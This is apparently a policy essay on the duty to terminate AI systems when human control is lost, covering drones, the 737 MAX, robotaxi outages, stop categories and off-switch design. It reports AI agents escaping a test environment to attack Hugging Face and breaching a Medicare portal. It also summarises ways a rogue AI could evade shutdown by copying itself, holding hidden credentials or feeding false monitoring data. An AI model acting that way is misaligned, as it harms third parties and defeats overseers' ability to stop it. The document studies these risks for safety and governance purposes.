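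The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. The condition fails if the knowledge and the responsibility belong to different people, because nobody then has both the understanding and the motive to prevent a mistake. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but leave all decisions about its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

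Neither condition requires a stop button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a controller need not be near the machine in space or time, and they suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might remain under control if planners give it a separate lane. A car could therefore meet both conditions even if nobody could stop it from outside. Conversely, the wolf classifier fails the tracking condition even though its owner can switch it off at any moment.

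The three abilities make a better trigger for termination because an inspector can measure them, for instance by pressing the button and timing the result. If every failure of tracking triggered the duty, institutions would have to terminate a large share of learned systems, because many respond to irrelevant features in their training data. Tracing is more useful after control is lost, when a court must decide who should have prevented the loss.

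The Delft account also explains why putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything.

### Four ways to lose control

People can lose control of a system when its communication link breaks, its supervisor is inattentive, its interface prevents the operator from controlling it, or the system acts against its instructions. The cause matters for the duty to terminate because in some of these cases the institution can still end the operation.

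| Kind of loss | What people can no longer do | Whether they can still end the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Broken link | Observe the machine or send it commands | Only if the machine carries its own stop |
| Inattentive supervisor | Notice the problem in time | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Interface that defeats the operator | Understand the problem, or make the right correction take effect | Sometimes, if they find the right switch soon enough |
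| System acting against instructions | Make commands take effect, and often see what the system is doing | If the off-switch does not depend on the system |

When a drone loses its radio link, the pilot loses all three abilities at once. Many drones then follow a program called return-to-home. After a few seconds without a signal, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to its starting point and lands. Nobody can steer it during the flight, but the pilot chose the height and destination beforehand and knows roughly where it is. The pilot has lost control by the test of abilities, but not by the test in *The Missing Boundary*, because the flight home is an authorised action.

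In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone called Fire Scout lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its lost-link program, and it flew about 23 miles, entering restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control. The operators had lost no more of their three abilities than the pilot of a drone that loses its link and flies home normally. The danger arose because the aircraft departed from the behaviour people had set in advance.

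A remote supervisor can lose control even when every communication link works, because vehicles may have to wait for help. Suppose one person supervises 40 driverless vehicles, each vehicle requests help once every two hours, and an average request takes two minutes. That makes 20 requests and 40 minutes of work an hour. If the requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as the average length of a request multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. Here ρ is two-thirds, so a vehicle waits four minutes on average. With 50 vehicles, the average wait rises to ten minutes. A power cut that darkened a city's traffic lights could make waits longer still, because dozens of vehicles might request help in the same minute.

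A vehicle that has stopped safely can wait four minutes for help, but one about to hit a cyclist has perhaps two seconds. A supervisor of 40 vehicles can therefore make decisions that are not urgent, such as whether a vehicle should drive around a fallen tree, but cannot control the next few seconds of any journey. The vehicle also has to detect its own difficulty before it can request help, so the supervisor will not hear about it if the software misreads the road with high confidence.

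Giving the supervisor only one vehicle does not solve the problem either, because people are poor at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed submarines towards the end of their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and more than one in four after that. These rates may not apply to driving, because a laboratory dial is duller than a road. However, Mackworth's volunteers had something to report every few minutes, while the supervisor of a good automated vehicle may wait for weeks.

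Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, finds the same pattern in the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The system that sets engine power malfunctioned, the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes, and when the autopilot disengaged they could no longer recover from the dive. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin argues that a regulator who mandates a task that people cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty. Htin is right that a law cannot create control merely by requiring somebody to watch, but the argument goes a little too far. A company can shorten shifts, test alertness and assign fewer vehicles to each person, and if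 it does none of these, the breach was avoidable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were awake and had their hands on the controls. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, whenever a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

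The Lion Air pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The captain countered it more than twenty times. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so he did not know what was moving the stabiliser, and several other warnings were sounding at once. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the fault within about four seconds. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, which makes d + r, in the terms used above, more than twice what the designers had assumed.

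The Ethiopian crew had a warning that Boeing issued after the Lion Air crash. They used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, so MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser. In a narrow sense they had terminated the system. But MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the switches also disabled the motor the crew needed to raise it. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup hand wheel. They apparently restored power to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Cutting power helps only if the machine can still reach a safe state afterwards, which by then this aircraft could do only with great difficulty.

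MCAS responded to false data as Boeing had designed it to. A system acts against instructions if it does something its operators have forbidden or continues after they have told it to stop. Strict obedience would not be a complete remedy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that a system that takes every command literally is also unsafe, because it may do things the speaker never intended. An institution therefore needs both a stop command and a list of permitted actions to have a clear basis for deciding whether the system has exceeded its instructions.

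### Losing control without noticing

An institution can lose control of a system without realizing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's own investigation. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It said so publicly on 21 July.

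OpenAI's discovery came seven days after the peak ended and twelve days after 8 July. OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems and could presumably have stopped them much sooner if it had known. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure when the two companies' security teams made contact, so the victim ended an attack that the responsible institution had not noticed. *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, in The Indian Express, reports that the stop system OpenAI announced in November 2026 halts a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This greatly reduces s, but almost all of the delay in July was in d.

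In another case the lag was much longer. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, and by then there was probably nothing left to terminate. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff there first saw the message the following afternoon.

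Legislators therefore have to decide whether the duty begins when control is lost, when the institution finds out, or when it should have found out. If the duty begins when control is lost, OpenAI was in breach for days without knowing it. If it begins when the institution finds out, the institution with the worst monitoring has the lightest duty. The usual test in negligence law is what a reasonable person would have known, which avoids both results. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A court would treat such signals as evidence, but it would have to allow for how much clearer they look afterwards.

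### The argument that the duty is empty

Even an institution that notices the loss at once cannot fulfil the Termination Obligation, because terminating a system is a way of controlling it, and the obligation arises only when human control is no longer possible. Nobody is bound to do the impossible, a maxim that the Roman jurist Celsus stated and that philosophers now shorten to "ought implies can". It follows that the obligation never binds anyone, since it applies only once nobody can comply with it.

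The argument is sound if "human control" covers every means of affecting a system, including cutting its power cable. But it fails if losing one ability counts as losing control, because people may still be able to shut the system down. For example, a company whose supervisor has fallen asleep has lost control of its robot in this sense, but a colleague can still press the stop button. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the definition. A legislator who based the trigger on the International AI Safety Report's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" would face most of the same difficulty, whereas the European wording can apply to an institution that can shut a model down but can no longer direct it.

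Courts also prefer to read a legal text in a way that gives it some effect, and The Public Voice can hardly have intended a rule that nobody could break. This supports the narrower reading of "control", but whatever the reading, an institution with no means of stopping its system cannot comply with a duty to terminate it.

### Cutting the power

People may still be able to cut the power to a system whose behaviour they cannot steer. A driver whose accelerator jams can no longer control the engine's speed, but can still switch it off. Similarly, a company whose warehouse robots ignore commands can open the main breaker at the charging station and remove the batteries from any robots still moving, if its staff can reach them safely.

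For AI that runs on computers, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined whether the American authorities could rely on this. They arranged the possible responses in six steps, from the mildest to the most drastic, and gave reasons why each might fail:

- Developers and deployers monitor the system, but it conceals what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
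- They cut its network access and revoke its passwords, but it holds others that nobody knows about.
- The developer shuts the model down, but copies are running on other companies' computers.
- The data centre's operator shuts the building down, but it may be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time.
- The authorities compel network companies to disconnect it, but they miss one path.
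- The utility cuts the electricity, but backup power keeps the building running, as it did in two recent events.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They add that officials and companies may not agree in time that humans have lost control, and that a capable AI system could prolong the disagreement by feeding them false monitoring data.

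Most of these obstacles arise when a government has to act against a company or without its help. The 2018 obligation falls on the institution itself, which needs no court order to switch off its own servers, so cutting the power is more workable for the institution than for a state. But Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may be able to move to other computers before anyone can order a shutdown. Cutting the power can also be dangerous with physical machines, since a drone that loses power falls and can injure people below. An institution can therefore sometimes fulfill the duty by cutting the power, but in many situations it could not comply, or could comply only by causing harm.

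### Acting before control is lost

The 2018 draft avoided the contradiction because its trigger, "if it will lose control of the system", applies while the institution can still act. English law has long treated drivers in a similar way. In *Kay v Butterworth* (1945), a man driving home from a night shift fell asleep and ran into a column of soldiers. He could not have steered while asleep, but the High Court held that he should have stopped when he felt drowsy.

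However, the draft's wording is too broad if "will" covers any loss that is bound to happen eventually. Almost every drone will lose its link at some point, so its owner would have to terminate it before its first flight. If "will" instead applies only when it is certain that a loss is imminent, the duty will almost never arise, because warnings are rarely certain.

Suppose a system gets out of control in one hour out of 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of those hours but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 10,000 hours, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. An institution that had to terminate the system at every alarm would nearly always do so unnecessarily, and its staff would soon be tempted to ignore the monitor.

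An alarm that is probably false can still justify a response. Htin recommends judge Learned Hand's formula from American negligence law, under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a loss of control would cause £100,000 of damage on average, an alarm with a 1% chance of being true means an expected loss of about £1,000. A £500 pause is then worth making every time, but deleting the software and withdrawing the fleet for perhaps £1 million is not. A duty to act on foreseen loss of control is therefore workable if the response can start with a cheap, reversible stop, which the word "terminate" in both versions of the guideline does not clearly allow.

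This approach helps little if the institution does not foresee the loss of control. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents continue after a warning that they were about to attack another company. The lawmaker again needs a standard for what the institution should have foreseen, and new kinds of systems may have no accepted practice to base it on.

### Installing the stop beforehand

An institution can also arrange for the system to stop without anyone having to decide to stop it. The duty would then be to install automatic termination before deployment, for example with a watchdog, an independent timer that triggers a stop when an expected signal fails to arrive. An institution that neglected this could not later argue that it was unable to stop the system, because it had caused that inability itself.

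Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that philosophers of responsibility reason in this way about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to avoid an accident but is still responsible for it because of the earlier choice to drink. They also discuss a pilot whose aircraft's systems prevent him from avoiding a collision. If he could have checked beforehand whether the systems would let him do his duty but didn't, he may be to blame for being "locked-in". Designers should make such checks possible.

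Contract law has a similar rule. In 1935 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Canada, heard a case about a fishing company that needed licences for five trawlers and received three. The company assigned them to its other boats, then claimed that it no longer had to pay for a trawler it had hired because it could not use it. The court held the company to the contract because its own choice had made performance impossible.

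The same reasoning protects an institution that was not at fault. If somebody secretly damages the brakes of a car, responsibility passes from the driver to that person. If the provider had concealed a defect in the robots' automatic stop, a supermarket that tested the stop every week would have a good defence, but the provider would not.

This reply replaces the Termination Obligation with a different duty. An institution that deployed a system without an automatic stop would be in breach from the first day, even if the system never caused any trouble, and it would no longer matter when control was lost. For a regulator this is mostly an advantage, since an inspector can examine a stop function before anyone is hurt. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation gives agents no access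 to its systems until it has checked that they stop all activity when told to. The drill should include agents working together, because about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

Automatic stops also have limits. A watchdog handles a broken link well, and a similar timer can stop a train whose driver no longer responds. It is less useful against a system that keeps sending normal signals while acting against instructions. In the MAX crashes, MCAS, itself an automatic safety intervention, acted on one faulty sensor and overrode pilots who were trying to keep the plane in the air. A stop function that relies on a single measurement can fail in the same way.

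Some institutions will also have installed and tested a proper stop and still be unable to end the system. French law distinguishes an obligation to achieve a result from an obligation to use the right means. The guideline's phrase "terminate the system" describes a result. When that result cannot be achieved, a legislator can still require the means. The institution would have to keep trying to stop the system, cut off what it can, warn the people in danger and tell the authorities what it knows. It can still do all of this, and in the Medicare case an early warning would have helped the Australian agency more than termination.

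### When the link drops for two seconds

All three replies leave a practical objection unanswered. If losing any one ability counts as losing control, the owner of a delivery robot would have to terminate it whenever its connection dropped for two seconds. That might happen thirty times a day to a robot that passes under bridges and between tall buildings. No company could run a service that way, and stopping in the road that often might well be more dangerous than driving on.

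Several authors deal with the problem by grading losses of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. This scale is useful for planning, but it sorts events by their consequences, and a robot's owner has to decide whether to terminate it before those are known. A duty that applied only after strict loss of control would come too late for anyone to carry it out.

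A time limit is easier to apply. The owner might have to act once the connection has been down for, say, ten seconds. But in two seconds the delivery robot covers just over three metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28. The limit has to be much shorter for the car, unless the car can handle the next few hundred metres by itself.

Whether control can be recovered also matters. A drone on its programmed flight home is on a known path to a safe landing, and its pilot will probably regain the link on the way. An agent that has copied itself to unknown computers may currently be causing no harm, but its owner has no such prospect of regaining control and should act at once. However, the institution that predicts whether control can be recovered has an interest in being optimistic. Danger is easier to check in advance because it depends largely on weight, speed, surroundings and the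 other facts in the risk assessment.

One rule can combine these considerations. For each machine and place, the institution sets a limit on gaps in human control, equal to the longest gap during which the machine will stay within the behaviour its risk assessment covered. When a gap reaches that limit, the machine must move to a safe state by itself. The institution must withdraw the machine from service if it fails to do so, or if gaps are longer or more frequent than the assessment assumed. An independent assessor should check the limit, as with a safety case.

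Under this rule the delivery robot may continue under the bridge, provided its sensors and brakes can deal with pedestrians for those two seconds. If the assessment assumed five short gaps a day and the records contain thirty, the company has to take the robot off that route until it repeats the assessment. The ordinary drone may fly home. The Fire Scout would have reached the limit when it failed to turn back as programmed, well before it came near Washington.

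## What it means to terminate a machine safely

A rule that sends a machine to a safe state works only if somebody has decided beforehand what that state is. The 2018 guideline does not define that state. People can end an AI system's control of a machine in at least six ways, and two of them leave the machine running.

| Act | What ends | Reversible? | Enough under the 2018 wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
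| Emergency stop | Hazardous movement | Yes, after a reset | Only if nobody can restart the system before people regain control |
| Controlled stop | The current task, in an orderly way | Yes | On the same condition |
| Fallback to a simpler controller | The AI's command of the machine | Yes | Probably, if the AI cannot take command back |
| Handover to a person | The AI's command of the machine | Yes | Probably, and it restores human control |
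| Suspension of a fleet | The service, in one area or everywhere | Yes | Yes, while it lasts, if it covers every place where control is lost |
| Permanent withdrawal | All use of the system | No, or only by starting again | Yes |

The obligation is to terminate "the system", meaning the AI system rather than the machine. A hospital that disconnects faulty dosing software but leaves the pump running at a preset rate has arguably complied. This reading makes the duty much less dangerous, since it doesn't require anyone to switch off an aircraft in mid-air. An emergency stop may not meet the obligation, because the AI software can keep running and send new commands as soon as someone presses reset.

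The obligation to terminate applies while human control is not possible, though a strict reader could object that only permanent withdrawal counts, because people terminate a contract or a job for good. The text gives no reason to keep the system off once the institution has found out why it lost control and shown that it has regained it.

Regulators already use partial, reversible suspensions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 because its cars kept driving into construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo still operates on surface streets and may return to freeways once it has shown effective corrective action. By contrast, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise eventually closed after regulators revoked its permit over a 2023 collision, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises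 doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Handing control back to a person works only if that person is ready to take it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The startled pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the handover, and all 228 people on board died.

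### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the actuators lose power immediately. This suits a light conveyor belt, which friction stops almost at once. *Glossaries*, an appendix to a robot manual, explains that a robot arm can leave its programmed path during such a stop because each joint may brake as fast as it can.

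In a category 1 stop, the control system brings the machine to rest under power and then removes the power. A robot arm stopped this way stays on its path, which matters if it is reaching between two other machines. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. An arm could then hold a car door in position while a worker fits a bolt, whereas without power it might sag.

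The choice of stop category can decide whether somebody gets hurt. The warehouse robot from the risk assessment, travelling at one metre per second, needs 0.33 metres to stop once its motors start slowing it. If a category 0 stop only disconnects the motors, and rolling friction slows the robot by just 0.2 metres per second every second, it coasts for 2.5 metres. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts. Brakes that close when the power fails would shorten the distance.

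According to a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, and must override every other function in every mode. wenglor's *Stop Category* says category 2 should not be used in dangerous situations, because it leaves the motor powered and a wrong command can make it move again. Requiring the power to be cut makes sense for machines that stay where they are without it.

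### Safe states with and without power

A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses no unacceptable risk. For a table saw, that means a stopped blade and no power. Other machines may need power or even movement to be safe, and the safe state can change within seconds. Before take-off, airline pilots calculate a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, they brake, but above it they normally take off on the remaining engine because too little runway is left to stop.

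The corresponding term for automated vehicles, "minimal risk condition", is narrower. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that stops in its lane with its hazard lights on may meet this definition even if it blocks an ambulance, because the definition covers only crash risk.

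A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), or about seven metres per second (25 kilometres an hour), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. A category 1 stop can prevent the fall if the robot kneels before the power goes off. But kneeling relies on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed. A designer could add a second, simpler balance program, or keep people farther away than the robot is tall.

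According to an IEEE report on humanoids (2025), most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable at rest. ISO, the international standards body, is therefore writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft under review. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard may not appear before mid-2028. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply to humanoids in shops or homes.

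An aircraft in flight has no stopped state. An airliner can glide without engine power, but it still has to land. The usual response to a failure is therefore to switch to simpler control. When sensors or computers fail on an Airbus airliner, the flight computers switch to programs with fewer automatic protections. In the last of these programs, the pilots' inputs move the control surfaces almost directly.

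The danger of stopping an insulin pump depends on how long it stays off. A short pause helps if the patient's blood sugar is falling, and many pumps pause automatically when this happens. But the fast-acting insulin in pumps wears off quickly, so a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. Many automatic systems therefore return to a preset rate when they lose the sensor signal. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator has only minutes if it stops, so a nurse must take over with a hand-squeezed bag.

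A power station can stop without harming anyone on site and still endanger the grid. Generators turn in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe, and when one stops, the rest begin to slow down. The frequency initially falls at a rate of f₀ΔP/(2HS), where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds their rotational energy could sustain output at that capacity. With S at 40 gigawatts and H at four seconds, losing one gigawatt lowers the frequency by 0.16 hertz per second. If no reserves responded, the frequency would fall in under eight seconds to 48.8 hertz, the level at which Britain's grid starts to cut off customers automatically.

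On 9 August 2019 it did reach that level, after a lightning strike and the loss of a wind farm and a gas power station. About 1.1 million customers lost power. Many small generators had made the shortage worse by disconnecting automatically, as their protection settings required. Although stopping was right for each machine, the combined effect harmed the grid. Robotaxi companies have since had the same problem with cars.

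### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases a car asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for an answer. Around 5 p.m. these requests rose far above normal, and cars stood waiting at dark intersections.

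CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports from a March 2026 hearing that about 70 remote assistants were available at any one time for the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail puts the fleet at 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 cars per assistant, and the blackout caused many of those cars to send requests for help at once.

CBS News and *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) also report that mobile networks failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators had required them to have one. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog of requests. These explanations call for different remedies, because more assistants would not help a car that cannot reach them.

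The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car is stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593, almost two per car, although it noted that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96%, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars.

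*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the harm. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units. Another car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire engine heading to a second fire. Stationary cars also held up city buses and trams in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes. The agency found 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, since crews had more urgent work than reporting incidents.

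Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that day and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that robotaxis were also blocking one another, so someone had to move certain cars before others could leave. A remote assistant who deals with each car separately may not notice that one is blocking another.

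Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., had the cars park and sent them back to depots in waves. It has since installed an alert for sudden increases in the cars' requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests. It also promised a permanent line of communication for large events and better training for hotline staff. But at the hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

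The new blackout settings address only one cause of cars getting stuck. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop on the roads of Wuhan. At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars stopped without pulling over, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

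The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and some waited for hours. Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles running into the stationary cars. A driver at 80 kilometres an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs almost 70 metres to stop, so a car standing in a fast lane at night is dangerous even with its hazard lights on.

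The police blamed a suspected "system failure". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) adds that this failure apparently triggered safety stops, which would mean that the cars responded to the fault as designed. Miller's *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (2026), an article for investors, blames a lost connection to the cloud and reports that China stopped issuing new permits on 29 April. Neither claim has firm support. The news reports from the days after the stoppage give no final cause and mention no remedy by Baidu.

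If Caixin Global is right, the Wuhan cars stopped because of a fault, while many of the San Francisco cars stopped because nobody answered their requests. Stopping was a cautious response that might have been acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but in both cities it blocked traffic because many cars did it at once.

### The case for steps, and the incentive to delay

Graded termination means a series of steps, from mild to severe. A robotaxi company might first refuse new passengers, then lower the speed, then park the cars in one district. The early steps cause little disruption and can be reversed, so the company can take them even when an alarm is probably false. Grading also lets an operator adapt the shutdown to the machine, for instance by making a humanoid kneel before its power goes off.

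The objection is that every mild step gives the operator a reason to postpone the next one. The afternoon of 20 December fits this pattern. Waymo began sending cars to depots at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) recounts that Waymo told a newspaper at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. By the time Waymo suspended the service almost two hours later, the ambulance was already waiting and the mayor had texted the company's chief executive about a blocked fire engine.

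Waymo had a respectable reason for waiting. A manager explained at the hearing that its protocol is to bring riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But that protocol also protects revenue, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led Waymo to wait. Waymo had also had an earlier warning. On an afternoon in June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

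Requiring an immediate stop would remove the excuse for delay but could cause more obstruction. If Waymo had halted every car where it stood when the first signals failed, hundreds might have blocked streets that were still passable. An authority that ordered a whole fleet to stop at once during rush hour would risk repeating what happened by accident in Wuhan.

### Deadlines and an ordered list of fallbacks

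The operator can keep the steps and lose the discretion to delay if it writes the list before deployment and attaches a deadline to each entry. When a deadline passes and the problem remains, the next step begins without anyone having to decide on it. The operator may move down the list faster than the deadlines require, but not more slowly. A list for a robotaxi at a dark traffic light might look like this, with invented limits:

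| Trigger | Required step |
|---|---|
| The car is unsure whether to cross | It asks a remote assistant and waits |
| No answer after 30 seconds | It crosses as at a four-way stop if its sensors show a clear junction, or else pulls over |
| Still blocking a lane after 2 minutes | The company sends a technician and lets police and firefighters move the car |
| Three times the usual number of 2-minute stops in a district within 10 minutes | No car there accepts new passengers, and empty cars park in waves |
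| No improvement after another 15 minutes | The company suspends the service in the city until an independent assessor agrees to a restart |

An assessor can add up the deadlines to find the longest possible delay before any step. In this list, if the number of stops reaches the threshold by the end of the ten-minute count, suspension follows no more than 25 minutes after the count began. A count starting at 5 p.m. on 20 December, when the requests surged, could have led to suspension by 5:25 instead of 5:55. That would have been before the dispatch to the second fire at 5:32, although cars already standing in the road would still have needed to move.

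Waymo's new alert could trigger such a list, but Waymo describes it only as a way for staff to respond sooner. It does not require them to take a specific step by a set deadline.

California has begun to set its own deadlines. Since July 2026, companies have had to be able to move cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an instruction, according to Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that a law the governor signed in September 2026 will add local penalties, from July 2028, for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay would exceed that limit, but a car could block a fire engine for 29 minutes without reaching it. The penalty limit is therefore a poor substitute for a deadline that triggers the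 next step.

Deadlines can also be wrong. A car that has to clear a lane within two minutes might drive over a fire hose, so each step needs a check that the movement is safe and an alternative if it is not. An independent assessor should compare the operator's time limits with the time it takes for harm to occur. SFMTA asked that companies expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and test the plans in exercises with city agencies. Such an exercise could show whether 70 assistants and the available tow trucks can meet the deadlines when hundreds of cars need help.

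The list must also include a step that does not depend on whatever has failed. If a lost connection caused the Wuhan stoppage, an instruction from headquarters to pull over would not have reached the cars. The cars would have needed an onboard program that could still steer them to the roadside, and technicians for any car whose program also failed. For a ventilator, the last step has to be a nurse with a manual resuscitation bag who can reach the patient within minutes.

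## Building an off-switch that works when it is needed

The last step on a fallback list has to work even when every earlier step has failed. Machine builders faced this problem long before AI, because a stuck relay or a crashed control program can also keep a motor running. They use an off-switch, which is any way of stopping a system that does not depend on the system's cooperation. The same few design principles apply whether the controller is a row of relays or a neural network.

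### Design principles

The stop must be independent of the controller it stops. A switch that cuts power to a delivery robot's motors through its own wiring meets this condition. An app that sends a stop message to the robot's main computer does not, because a frozen computer cannot act on the message. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle for automated driving in which any software module can trigger a safe stop, and a separate system removes torque from the drives when someone presses a switch on the vehicle or uses a certified wireless transmitter.

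The machine should also stop whenever its off-switch circuit loses power. In a typical circuit, current through a coil holds the motor's supply contacts closed against a spring. If someone cuts the wire, the battery dies or a plug works loose, the current stops, the spring opens the contacts and the motor shuts off. Trains have used the same idea since the nineteenth century. Air pressure holds their brakes off, so the brakes come on if a hose bursts. The drawback is that any loose plug in the circuit stops the machine, usually when there was no need to stop.

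A single switch can still fail, for example if an electric arc welds its contacts together. Designers therefore use two channels, either of which can stop the machine alone. This achieves little unless the equipment also tests itself, because one channel can fail unnoticed and the other may fail years later. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect. In ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, the highest design category combines duplicate channels with diagnostic coverage of about 99%, according to IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023).

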